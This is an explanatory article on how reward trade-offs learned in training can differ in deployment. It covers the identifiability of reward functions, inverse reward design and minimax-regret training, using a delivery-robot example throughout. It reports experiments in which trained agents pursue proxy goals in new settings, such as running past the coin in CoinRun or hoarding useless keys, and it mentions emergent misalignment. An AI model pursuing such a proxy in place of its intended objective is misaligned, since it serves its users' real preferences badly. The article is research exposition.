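# When trade-offs in deployment differ from those in training: how an AI system can check, and what it should do

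## What does it mean for trade-offs to differ between training and deployment?

An AI system that acts for people often has to trade one thing for another, such as speed for safety or money for convenience. Nobody can specify the right balance for every situation in advance, so developers train the system on a limited set of situations, correct it until its choices there look right, and then deploy it in situations that differ from those. A *trade-off mismatch* is a choice in deployment for which the balance learned in training is either unsettled or wrong.

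This subject is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers actually want. It overlaps with an older topic in machine learning, *distribution shift*, which covers any difference between the situations a system encounters in training and in deployment. Many such differences don't change the trade-offs. For example, a delivery robot could drive down a thousand unfamiliar streets and never face a choice that its training didn't settle.

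### Rewards, weights and exchange rates

Most of the research uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The system is called the *agent*. Its *environment* consists of the states it can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or step, and the agent tries to maximize the total.

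Reward functions can take any form, but one simple form makes trade-offs easy to see. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the reward for a whole path ξ as a weighted sum of features:

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Each feature φ counts something about the path, such as its steps or the cells of grass it crosses, and each weight w sets how much one unit of that feature adds to or subtracts from the path's score. In one example, the designer of a ground robot picks weights to balance route length against time spent on grass.

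The agent's choices depend on the ratios between weights rather than on any single weight, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of paths unchanged. The ratio between two weights is an *exchange rate*, the amount of one outcome that the agent would give up for one unit of the other. If a step has weight −1 and a cell of grass has weight −3, crossing one cell of grass is as bad as taking three steps, so the robot will add two steps to its path to avoid the cell, but not four.

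The *intended objective* is the reward function that captures what the designers want, including in situations they did not think of. The *proxy reward* is the reward function they wrote down or the system learned. The two can lead to the same choice in every training situation but to different choices later.

### One cell of grass

Suppose designers train a delivery robot on a grid of pavement and grass. In one case, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a single grass cell, and the designers approve. In another, the only way round the grass would take six extra steps. The robot crosses the grass, and they approve that too.

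We write g for the number of steps that one grass cell is worth. A detour of d steps beats crossing whenever d is smaller than g, so the first approval implies that g is at least 2, and the second that g is at most 6. Training has supplied no other information about grass. Every reward function with g between 2 and 6 would have produced the approved behaviour, and we call these the *compatible reward functions*. Two of them, with g = 3 and g = 5, are enough to show which later choices training determines.

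| Detour round one grass cell | If grass is worth 3 steps | If grass is worth 5 steps | Does training settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 extra step | take the detour | take the detour | yes |
| 4 extra steps | cross the grass | take the detour | no |
| 8 extra steps | cross the grass | cross the grass | yes |

Training never included a one-step or an eight-step detour, but it still determines the answer for both, because every value of g compatible with training gives the same answer in each case. The answer for a four-step detour remains undetermined because it depends on which compatible value of g is used. More varied approvals would narrow the interval of compatible values, up to limits that can be derived theoretically.

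If the map also has a flower bed, the sum needs a third term for it. No training route touched flowers, so that term was always zero, and any weight on flowers is consistent with the training record. Avoiding the flower bed might be worth nothing, or a thousand extra steps, or there might even be a bonus for trampling it that would send the robot out of its way to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with lava. Their designer expects only grass, dirt and the target, so no weight on lava would have changed anything she saw in training.

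Past choices can fail to show whether a person wants more or less of even a familiar feature. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights from two of a customer's past choices. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. Both times she took the non-stop flight, because avoiding stops mattered most to her. The weights +1, −5 and +2 would produce the same two bookings, but an assistant that happens to learn them favours expensive night flights. From the next list, it picks the worst flight by her standards.

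The gap doesn't show in such an assistant's behaviour, because the assistant ranks every option with the same set of weights. A delivery robot that ended training at g = 3 crosses the grass to avoid a four-step detour as smoothly as it does to avoid an eight-step one.

### Three ways for trade-offs to come apart

The simplest kind of mismatch is a new choice, where the features mean what they did in training but the environment combines them in a way that training never did. The four-step detour and the flower bed are both examples. Shah and colleagues showed the effect in a trained agent using a small game. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys a monster on contact. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields first made sense. In test episodes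 of 200 steps, the agent usually destroyed all the monsters early, after which shields were useless. It kept collecting them anyway, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

A mismatch can also arise when two features that always occurred together in training occur separately in deployment. Suppose every grass cell in the robot's training was part of someone's front lawn. The designers' approvals then show only that the penalties for crossing grass and entering private property add up to between 2 and 6 steps. Grass might account for all of that total or none of it. When the robot reaches a public verge, it is again unclear whether even a one-step detour is worthwhile, because grass on public land might carry no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set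 up a similar case with two terrain sensors that agree throughout training. At test time, a new terrain registers as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other, and a robot that follows its written reward literally may drive straight there.

Users' preferences can also change. After a drought the customers reseed their lawns, and they would now rather have the robot walk ten extra steps than cross one. The robot's sensors register the same grass and pavement as before, so when a detour would take eight extra steps, it follows its training and crosses the grass, which is now the wrong choice. Research on distribution shift is of limited help here. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual causes of a gap between training and test: data that never represented the real world, a distribution that drifts over time, and inputs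 that an adversary has altered. All of these concern what the agent encounters, which may stay the same when its users change their minds.

The agent's chances of noticing a difference by itself vary across these cases. It can in principle detect a new choice without outside help. The robot has to compare the detour on offer with the interval from 2 to 6, which takes little more than arithmetic, provided it kept the whole interval and not just one number from it. The agent can detect separated features only if its inputs still distinguish them. In one of the harder tests in *Inverse Reward Design*, a classifier sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluated it, so some lava was labelled "target". Every method did worse in this setup. Similarly, a robot whose map has a single label, "lawn", cannot discover that grass and private property no longer coincide. The agent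 cannot detect changed priorities alone, however carefully it keeps its records. It needs a complaint, a correction or an answer to a question.

An AI system can also notice that a trade-off differs from those in training without knowing what to do about it. For example, a robot that finds the four-step detour open still doesn't know whether the customers' exchange rate is above or below 4.

### Goal misgeneralization

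The best-known experiments on this family of failures concern whole goals. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended objective. Koch and colleagues gave what they describe as the first explicit empirical demonstrations of this. They first called it an "objective robustness failure" and switched to the newer name in a later version of the paper.

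Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

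Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the end. Then they generated new levels and put the coin at a random, reachable spot. The agent avoided obstacles as well as before, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level, hitting the coin only occasionally and by accident. The designers had specified the reward correctly, giving it only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward, so training on those levels could not favour one over the other.

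Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the training levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ignored it at test time. At 2%, the agent ignored it about a third as often as before. Including a few levels in which the two goals conflict can greatly reduce this failure, if the designers know which two goals to separate.

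The original agent had two outputs, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. On 950 images from various stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, so the estimate tracked the wall. Koch and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes its actions better than "reach the end", which means the two outputs had learned different proxies for the coin.

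Other groups have repeated the basic result. Shah and colleagues found that the agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it picked up coins only by bumping into them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, scored the game differently from the original paper and reported that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That sounds respectable until one sees their baseline, a policy that does nothing except move or jump to the right at random, which got it in 55.50%. They put the small difference down to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. (They had a proprietary remedy to promote, and CoinRun has since served as a testing ground for detectors, but the baseline comparison stands without it.)

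CoinRun is an unusual example of a trade-off failure because the agent gave the coin no visible weight. A second game from Koch and colleagues is a closer fit. The agent opens chests for reward, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was nearly always worthwhile. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still valued keys as it had learned to when they were scarce. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys had no use.

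Trade-offs can differ even when designers ask for the right thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when that objective is perfect. For the delivery robot, misspecification would be a designer writing g = 3 when the customers' rate is 5, and misgeneralization would be the robot learning 3 even though every approval it got was correct. The distinction matters to whoever has to repair the training process, but in both cases the robot crosses the grass at the four-step detour.

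### Why this is not plain incompetence

A system can also fail in a new environment by becoming bad at its task. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they swapped the expert for a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it round every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included the running score. It ended up well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

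Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that it could do the task after a little more tuning, and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. "Goal" here describes behaviour. Neither they nor Koch and colleagues claim that the agent explicitly represents what it pursues.

The remedies differ too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes things worse because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

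It is much less clear how often this happens outside demonstrations. Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how common it is. Researchers on language models now cite goal misgeneralization as a precedent for newer findings. For example, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with "emergent misalignment", in which further training on a narrow topic leaves a model misaligned on many other topics.

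In the most systematic study in simple environments, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. The agents chose fairly consistently, even though training had done nothing to constrain most of these choices. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

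The source of those preferences is less reassuring. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second no longer rewarded them. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Koch and colleagues found the reverse in their maze, where an agent trained on a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. The reward didn't favour shape or colour in either case, so the preference must have come from something else in the set-up, such as the network, the images or the order of training.

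## How much does training settle about choices in a new environment?

More approvals would narrow the range of values that the delivery robot could put on a cell of grass. But if all the approvals come from one environment, some uncertainty about the reward function will remain, however many the designers give. That uncertainty usually does no harm while the robot stays in that environment, but it can reverse the robot's choices when the environment changes.

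Most of the theory concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the observed actions of an "expert". Designers who approve a robot's routes provide much the same kind of evidence as an expert who drives them.

### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function an observer could not detect even with unlimited data.

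One such change moves reward in time. Agents usually discount the future: for each step they have to wait for a reward, they multiply it by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and someone adds 90 points to the robot's reward for entering a side street and subtracts 100 points when it leaves one step later. A loss of 100 one step away counts as a loss of 90 now, so the two cancel and the side street is exactly as attractive as before. The general version is *potential shaping*. It picks any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for going from s to s′ by action a with

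R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Another undetectable change moves reward between the possible results of a single action. If an action sometimes leads to one place and sometimes to another, the agent can't choose which result it gets, so only the average reward affects whether it takes the action. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves this average *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the state in which the agent ends up. Finally, the reward for anything that can't be reached in training can take any value.

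An observer learns more from an expert who sometimes makes mistakes than from a perfect one. A perfect expert's choices show which action is best in each state, but not by how much. If the expert errs more often when two options are close in value, as the usual statistical models assume, the frequency of errors also shows how close the options are.

If the robot stays in the environment where it trained, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with such an error-prone expert, every reward function consistent with the evidence ranks all policies in that environment in the same order as the true one. The guarantee holds only if the expert chooses in the way the algorithm assumes.

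### A change in the odds

Suppose a robot can take a short cut through a covered market, but can't see in advance whether the market is empty or crowded. In training, it is crowded half the time and empty the other half. The robot can instead take a pavement route, which always earns 0.5 points. One candidate reward function gives 1 point for crossing the market, whether it is empty or crowded. Another gives 3 points for crossing an empty market and −1 for crossing a crowded one.

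| Chance of a crowd | Average if flat (1, 1) | Average if lopsided (3, −1) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training) | 1 | 1 | market under both |
| 0.9 (deployment) | 1 | −0.6 | market if flat, pavement if lopsided |

The robot could not tell the two sets of rewards apart however many training trips it made, because both make the market worth 1 on average. In deployment, they lead to different choices. A robot that happens to have learned the flat rewards will push through a crowd nine times out of ten, even though its customers may want it to stay on the pavement.

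The gap can be as large as one likes. Write τ₁(s, a) for the probabilities of where action a leads from state s in training, and τ₂(s, a) for the same probabilities in deployment. Take any reward function R₁, and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. In their Theorem 4.2, Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward function R₂ satisfies both of these conditions:

- in training, its averages match those of R₁ everywhere: E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] when s′ follows τ₁(s, a);
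- in deployment, its averages match L: E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) when s′ follows τ₂(s, a), for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

If R₁ is what the customers want, the algorithm could learn R₂ instead without any sign of trouble. For example, rewards of −122.75 for an empty market and 124.75 for a crowded one would make the market worth 100 in deployment, while the training average would still be 1.

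Skalse and Abate extend this by measuring how differently two reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that if the transition probabilities change in even a single state, the reward functions that training leaves open include pairs at the maximum distance of 1. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to go right is equally likely to move directly right, up and right, or down and right. One reward scheme gives 3 points for a move directly right and nothing for diagonals. Another takes away 3 points for a move directly right and gives 3 for each rightward diagonal. Both schemes reverse the signs for leftward moves, so trying to go right is worth 1 on average and trying to go left is worth −1. If the grid is no longer slippery, the agent goes right under the first scheme and left under the second.

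They also prove the same for patience. The 90 points gained by entering the side street and the 100 lost by leaving it cancel only at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with a factor of 0.8 counts the later loss as 80, so it gains 10 points by taking the side street. An algorithm that learns from people with one degree of patience and then plans with another can therefore get trade-offs between now and later badly wrong.

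These worst-case results show that a bad reward function fits the evidence, but they don't show that an algorithm will pick it. The result for small changes also depends on there being no limit on the size of rewards. If the chance of a crowd rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, the rewards would have to be 81 and −79 to bring the market's average down to −0.6. If rewards had to stay between −10 and 10, a shift of that size could move the average by at most 0.2.

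Another way to try to avoid the problem is to assume that reward depends only on the current state and the action, and not on where the action leads. Skalse and Abate point out that this rules out redistribution, and with it their proof for changed transitions, but they expect the overall picture to stay much the same. For example, we can attach the 3 and the −1 to the step that the robot spends inside the empty or the crowded market, and the two reward functions again agree in training and disagree afterwards.

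Asking people to compare outcomes reveals more about their preferences than watching their choices. Someone with lopsided preferences clearly favours either crossing the empty market or crossing the crowded one, while someone with flat preferences has no favourite. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every transition that can occur in training. They add that this relies heavily on modelling people's errors correctly.

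### Watching people in several environments

A second training environment can also distinguish lopsided preferences from flat ones. If training had included a district where the market is crowded three days out of four, the average there would have been 0 for lopsided preferences and still 1 for flat ones, so people with lopsided preferences would have taken the pavement.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the exact condition under which two environments are enough. Their experts maximize reward plus a bonus, of strength λ, for varying their actions, and reward depends on state and action only. If an expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), then any guess v(s) about how valuable each state is gives a reward function that explains the behaviour:

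r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. One environment therefore leaves one free number for each state. An expert with the same reward function in a second environment yields a second equation for the same r, with its own unknown values. Setting the two equal gives a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. One degree of freedom always survives, because adding a constant to every reward changes nobody's behaviour. The reward function is recoverable up to that constant if and only if the matrix built from the blocks

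[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ], stacked over all actions a,

has rank 2|S| − 1. Here I is the identity matrix, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities for action a in the two environments.

Ordinary variation between environments can meet this condition, even though it looks demanding. It held in all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, and in a grid of 100 states where the two environments differed only in how often a move went somewhere other than intended.

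No number of experts can reveal the full reward if the environment contains something that changes by itself, such as the weather or the stock market. A reward for sunny days, for example, doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, so behaviour can't reveal it. This is mostly harmless, and Rolland and colleagues show when: training environments generalize to a new one if and only if watching an expert in the new one would reveal nothing further about the reward. In a windy grid, they could not recover the true reward from any number of experts, but the reward they inferred from four experts in different winds produced the right policy in a new wind. An undetected reward for sunny days becomes a problem only if the deployed system can affect the weather. A delivery robot is unlikely to do so, but deployment may give other systems power over things they could only observe in training.

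Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in the rank condition, which relies on perfect knowledge of each expert's policy, whereas real algorithms work from a limited number of demonstrations. In their counterexample, both experts want to be in the same one of two states. Actions have no effect in one training environment and almost none in the other, so both experts look nearly optimal even under the opposite of the true reward. The rank condition still holds, yet an agent trained on the reversed reward does very badly in a new environment where actions matter.

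Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are, the *principal angles* between the sets of reward changes that cannot be detected in each. They prove that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any new transition probabilities if the experts acted in sufficiently different environments, and that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in those probabilities. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, even the smallest change prevents transfer. The results differ because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards, tie them to state and action, and accept a small loss.

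Demonstrations are expensive, so it also matters where designers ask for them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm chooses for itself. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, and then asks the expert to act wherever a demonstration would add most to what it knows. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the grass example. After the opening phase, the worst loss over the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside that set, the bound on the loss has a second term:

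loss ≤ (a part that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (a part proportional to g⊥ · B²)

B is the largest size the weights can have, and g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on combinations of weights that no training environment could reveal. Only demonstrations in different environments, not more in the same ones, reduce the second part.

In experiments by Villin and colleagues, learning rewards from varied environments reduced the worst loss in new ones. They tested rewards learned from 100 demonstrations on 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, using all ten in turn cut the worst loss to about a sixth of that from a single environment, and choosing among them cleverly added little. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others unusual, choosing cleverly roughly halved the loss from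 a single environment, while using all ten in turn cut it by only a fifth.

In a further test with 100 mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same. The environments were small, with 20 to 49 states, and the algorithm knew how random the simulated experts were.

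### Giving more weight to rare cases

A system may learn little from training cases that separate two goals if those cases are rare. Koch and colleagues' CoinRun agents improved as more training levels moved the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why the share of such cases matters and what to do when it is small.

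They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best possible true score by more than a threshold C, where total scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy that passes training pursues the proxy in deployment and falls short of the best possible true score by more than βC. For example, if the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99 of 100 training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of its possible score in training. If training tolerates a 1% shortfall, it can stop without changing the mouse's habit.

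Their alternative changes what training optimizes. *Regret* is the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. Training minimizes regret on the mix of levels where it is largest, instead of maximizing the average score over a fixed mix. An adversary, a second program, looks for levels with high regret and puts more of them into training. An agent that sees which level it is in could in principle have no regret anywhere. Any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum therefore comes within ε of the best true score on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. The same criterion can also guide individual choices in deployment.

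The adversary helps by giving the mouse more practice on levels where its regret is high. A mouse that runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret in almost all other mazes. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and these grow from one level in a thousand to a much larger share of training. The designers don't have to know beforehand what the proxy goal is.

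Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the right behaviour in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. Training with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score in each, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

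Knowing the best possible score helps the adversary a lot, though, and real designers seldom know it. When the same adversary estimated that score from the agent's best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. The agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are few chests, so its best attempts gave misleading estimates. When none of the training levels were distinguishing, the adversaries had nothing to amplify unless their edits could create such levels.

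The method also needs a reliable reward in the rare cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. This is hard to ensure, because designers are most likely to have written the wrong reward for situations they hardly thought about. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary that seeks out those situations will train the agent thoroughly on the wrong reward.

### When feedback confuses means with ends

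The positive results all depend on a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate find that if the aim is to rank every policy correctly, the standard model of an error-prone chooser can be wrong only about how often people make errors.

One likely error is overlooking that people choose things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that concludes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

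They built a small environment in which a slight confusion of this kind produces the worst possible outcome. It has three states. The *common* state has reward 0, the *instrumental* goal has reward −1, and the *terminal* goal has a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, accepting the reward of −1 each time in order to reach M.

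If M is 100 and ε is 1/1,000, a full cycle takes 1,002 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.1 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 points instead of −1, because people were always pleased to get there. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 5 learned points per step, while one that keeps moving gets only about 0.1. So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, this happens once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

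They also show that a standard way of learning from human comparisons can cause the confusion. The method assumes that people judge a short clip by the rewards in it. If people also count what they expect to follow, and compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward converges on each state's long-run value instead of its reward. This happens even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. The result also weakens the case for questions about outcomes. Those questions could distinguish flat from lopsided preferences in the market only if people judged each crossing by what happened in it.

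It is unclear how often this happens outside the example. The severe outcome requires a valuable state that the agent can't revisit often and an unpleasant but useful state where it can stay for a long time. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic environments to contain both. However, their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state case, and they think their definition of confusion is too strict to hold exactly in practice.

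### What varied training can and cannot buy

The number of training situations matters less than whether they change the consequences of the same actions. A thousand more trips past a market that is crowded half the time would teach the robot nothing about how to treat crowds, while a few trips in a busier district would be enough to teach it. A single public verge would show more about how much avoiding grass matters by itself than ten thousand front lawns. Designers who can easily vary the environment should therefore look for conditions where plausible objectives would lead to different actions, and make those conditions a meaningful part of training.

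Varying the training environments in this way can't show how much a flower bed matters if none of them contains flowers. It also can't correct feedback that is wrong in the same way everywhere, or account for customers who change their minds after a drought. The guarantees also come from small environments. Rolland and colleagues' rank test needs a table of every state and every transition probability, which the developers of a general-purpose assistant could not write down. They can still vary its training, but they have no comparable way to calculate when they have varied it enough.

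## How can an agent work out which choices its training left open?

To check whether its training left a choice open, an agent has to keep every reward function that fits the training instead of settling on one. It then finds the best option under each and treats the choice as open if those options differ.

### Checking a choice against the whole range

For the delivery robot, crossing one cell of grass is as bad as taking g steps, where g is between 2 and 6. A detour of d steps is therefore better than crossing by g − d. With a four-step detour, this difference is between −2 and 2, so the choice is open. With an eight-step detour, it is between −6 and −2, so crossing is better for every possible value of g.

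The robot only has to look at the two ends of the range, because g − d changes in a straight line as g changes. A similar check works for linear reward functions with many features, if the approvals also take the form of limits on weighted sums. Finding the largest and smallest advantage of one option over another is then a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

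The four-step detour is easy to miss as an open choice because it lies exactly halfway between the two detours in training and involves the same pavement and grass. The eight-step detour is longer than any the robot met in training, but its training still settles that choice. An alarm for unusual inputs would flag the eight-step detour and miss the four-step one.

Many systems can't run this check because they don't keep the range of reward functions that fit their feedback. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that most reward-learning methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and act as if it were the true one. In their alternative, the agent keeps every reward function that the feedback hasn't ruled out. For each available option, it computes the most that choosing it could lose, compared with the best alternative,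 under any of the remaining functions. The smallest of these worst-case losses measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

At the four-step detour, either route could be 2 steps worse than the other, so the measure is 2. At a three-step detour, crossing could lose 3 steps but the detour could lose only 1, so the measure is 1. It falls to 0 when the choice is settled. A designer could use this number to let the robot carry on when an open choice hardly matters. If the number is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if no more is available, accepting a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it only in a proof-of-concept experiment.

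### Treating a written reward as evidence

The check is only as good as the set of reward functions the agent runs it on. Two approvals give the delivery robot a clear range, but designers often write a reward function with exact numbers, which seems to leave no range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recover a range by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, a method they call *inverse reward design*.

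"Inverse Reward Design" compares interpreting a reward function to interpreting speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. What a statement implies depends on what the speaker could have said instead. Similarly, the absence of a penalty for lava would suggest that lava is acceptable if the designer had been thinking about lava, but it is very little evidence if she was thinking only about lawns and dirt paths.

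The method starts from an assumption about designers: they are more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour they really want *in the training environment*. We write w\* for the designer's true weights, w̃ for the weights she wrote, and φ̃ for the average feature counts (steps, cells of grass and so on) when a robot follows w̃ in training. The probability that she would write w̃ is then

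P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · w\*·φ̃)

The term w\*·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that her written reward produces. The parameter β sets how good she is at writing rewards. She picks a reward function at random if β is 0, and almost always picks one that produces the best possible behaviour if β is large.

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a *posterior*, the probability of each possible w\* after seeing what she wrote:

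P(w\* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the *prior*, the probability the robot gave w before seeing any reward function. Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ̃) over every reward function the designer might have written, each with its own φ̃.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tests it on two maps, one with a two-step detour round a grass cell and one with a six-step detour. She considers four values for a cell of grass, 1, 3, 5 and 7 steps, and writes down 3. Her true rate g is one of the same four, and the robot starts out thinking them equally likely. With 3, the robot takes the short detour and crosses the grass on the other map, at a total cost of 2 + g. Writing 5 would have produced the same routes. Writing 1 would have made it cross on both maps, at a cost of 2g, and writing 7 would have made it take both detours, at a cost of 8. The formula then gives these probabilities:

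| How good the designer is | g = 1 | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| β = 1 | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| β = 5 | 0.7% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 0.7% |

She wrote 3, but the robot considers 5 just as likely at every value of β, because both numbers would have produced the same routes in training. This is enough to show that training left open whether to take a four-step detour.

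The robot has to divide by Z̃(w). Otherwise it would favour g = 1 simply because the penalty for crossing grass is smallest at that value. Dividing compares the routes she got with the routes she could have got. If g were really 1, writing 1 would have served her better than writing 3, so her choice of 3 is evidence against g = 1.

The formula also handles the flower bed. Neither map contains flowers, so the posterior for their weight is the same as the prior.

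### From the posterior to a route

Z̃(w) is easy to compute with four candidate rewards and two maps. In general, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward function the designer could have written, and there may be infinitely many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a sample of reward functions, plans with each, and adds up the results. It worked better when they also included the candidate w in the sum.

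The other approximation sums over possible paths instead of possible reward functions. This amounts to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on imaginary data. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers her weights from those demonstrations. The more it trusts her, the larger β is.

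The robot then has to choose a path. It draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior, scores each path by whichever of these weights makes it look worst, and takes the path with the highest score:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

This is *worst-case planning*, and its results also depend on which outcome the designers choose to count as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a more cautious version that looks for the worst weights separately at every step, and it was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the whole-path version needs a single draw with pessimistic weights for every kind of terrain, and a limited sample may not contain one.

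A robot that plans for the worst case steers away from terrain whose weight is uncertain, without explicitly warning that the choice is open. The disagreement check needs only the same draws. The robot can find the best path under each wᵢ and see whether the paths match.
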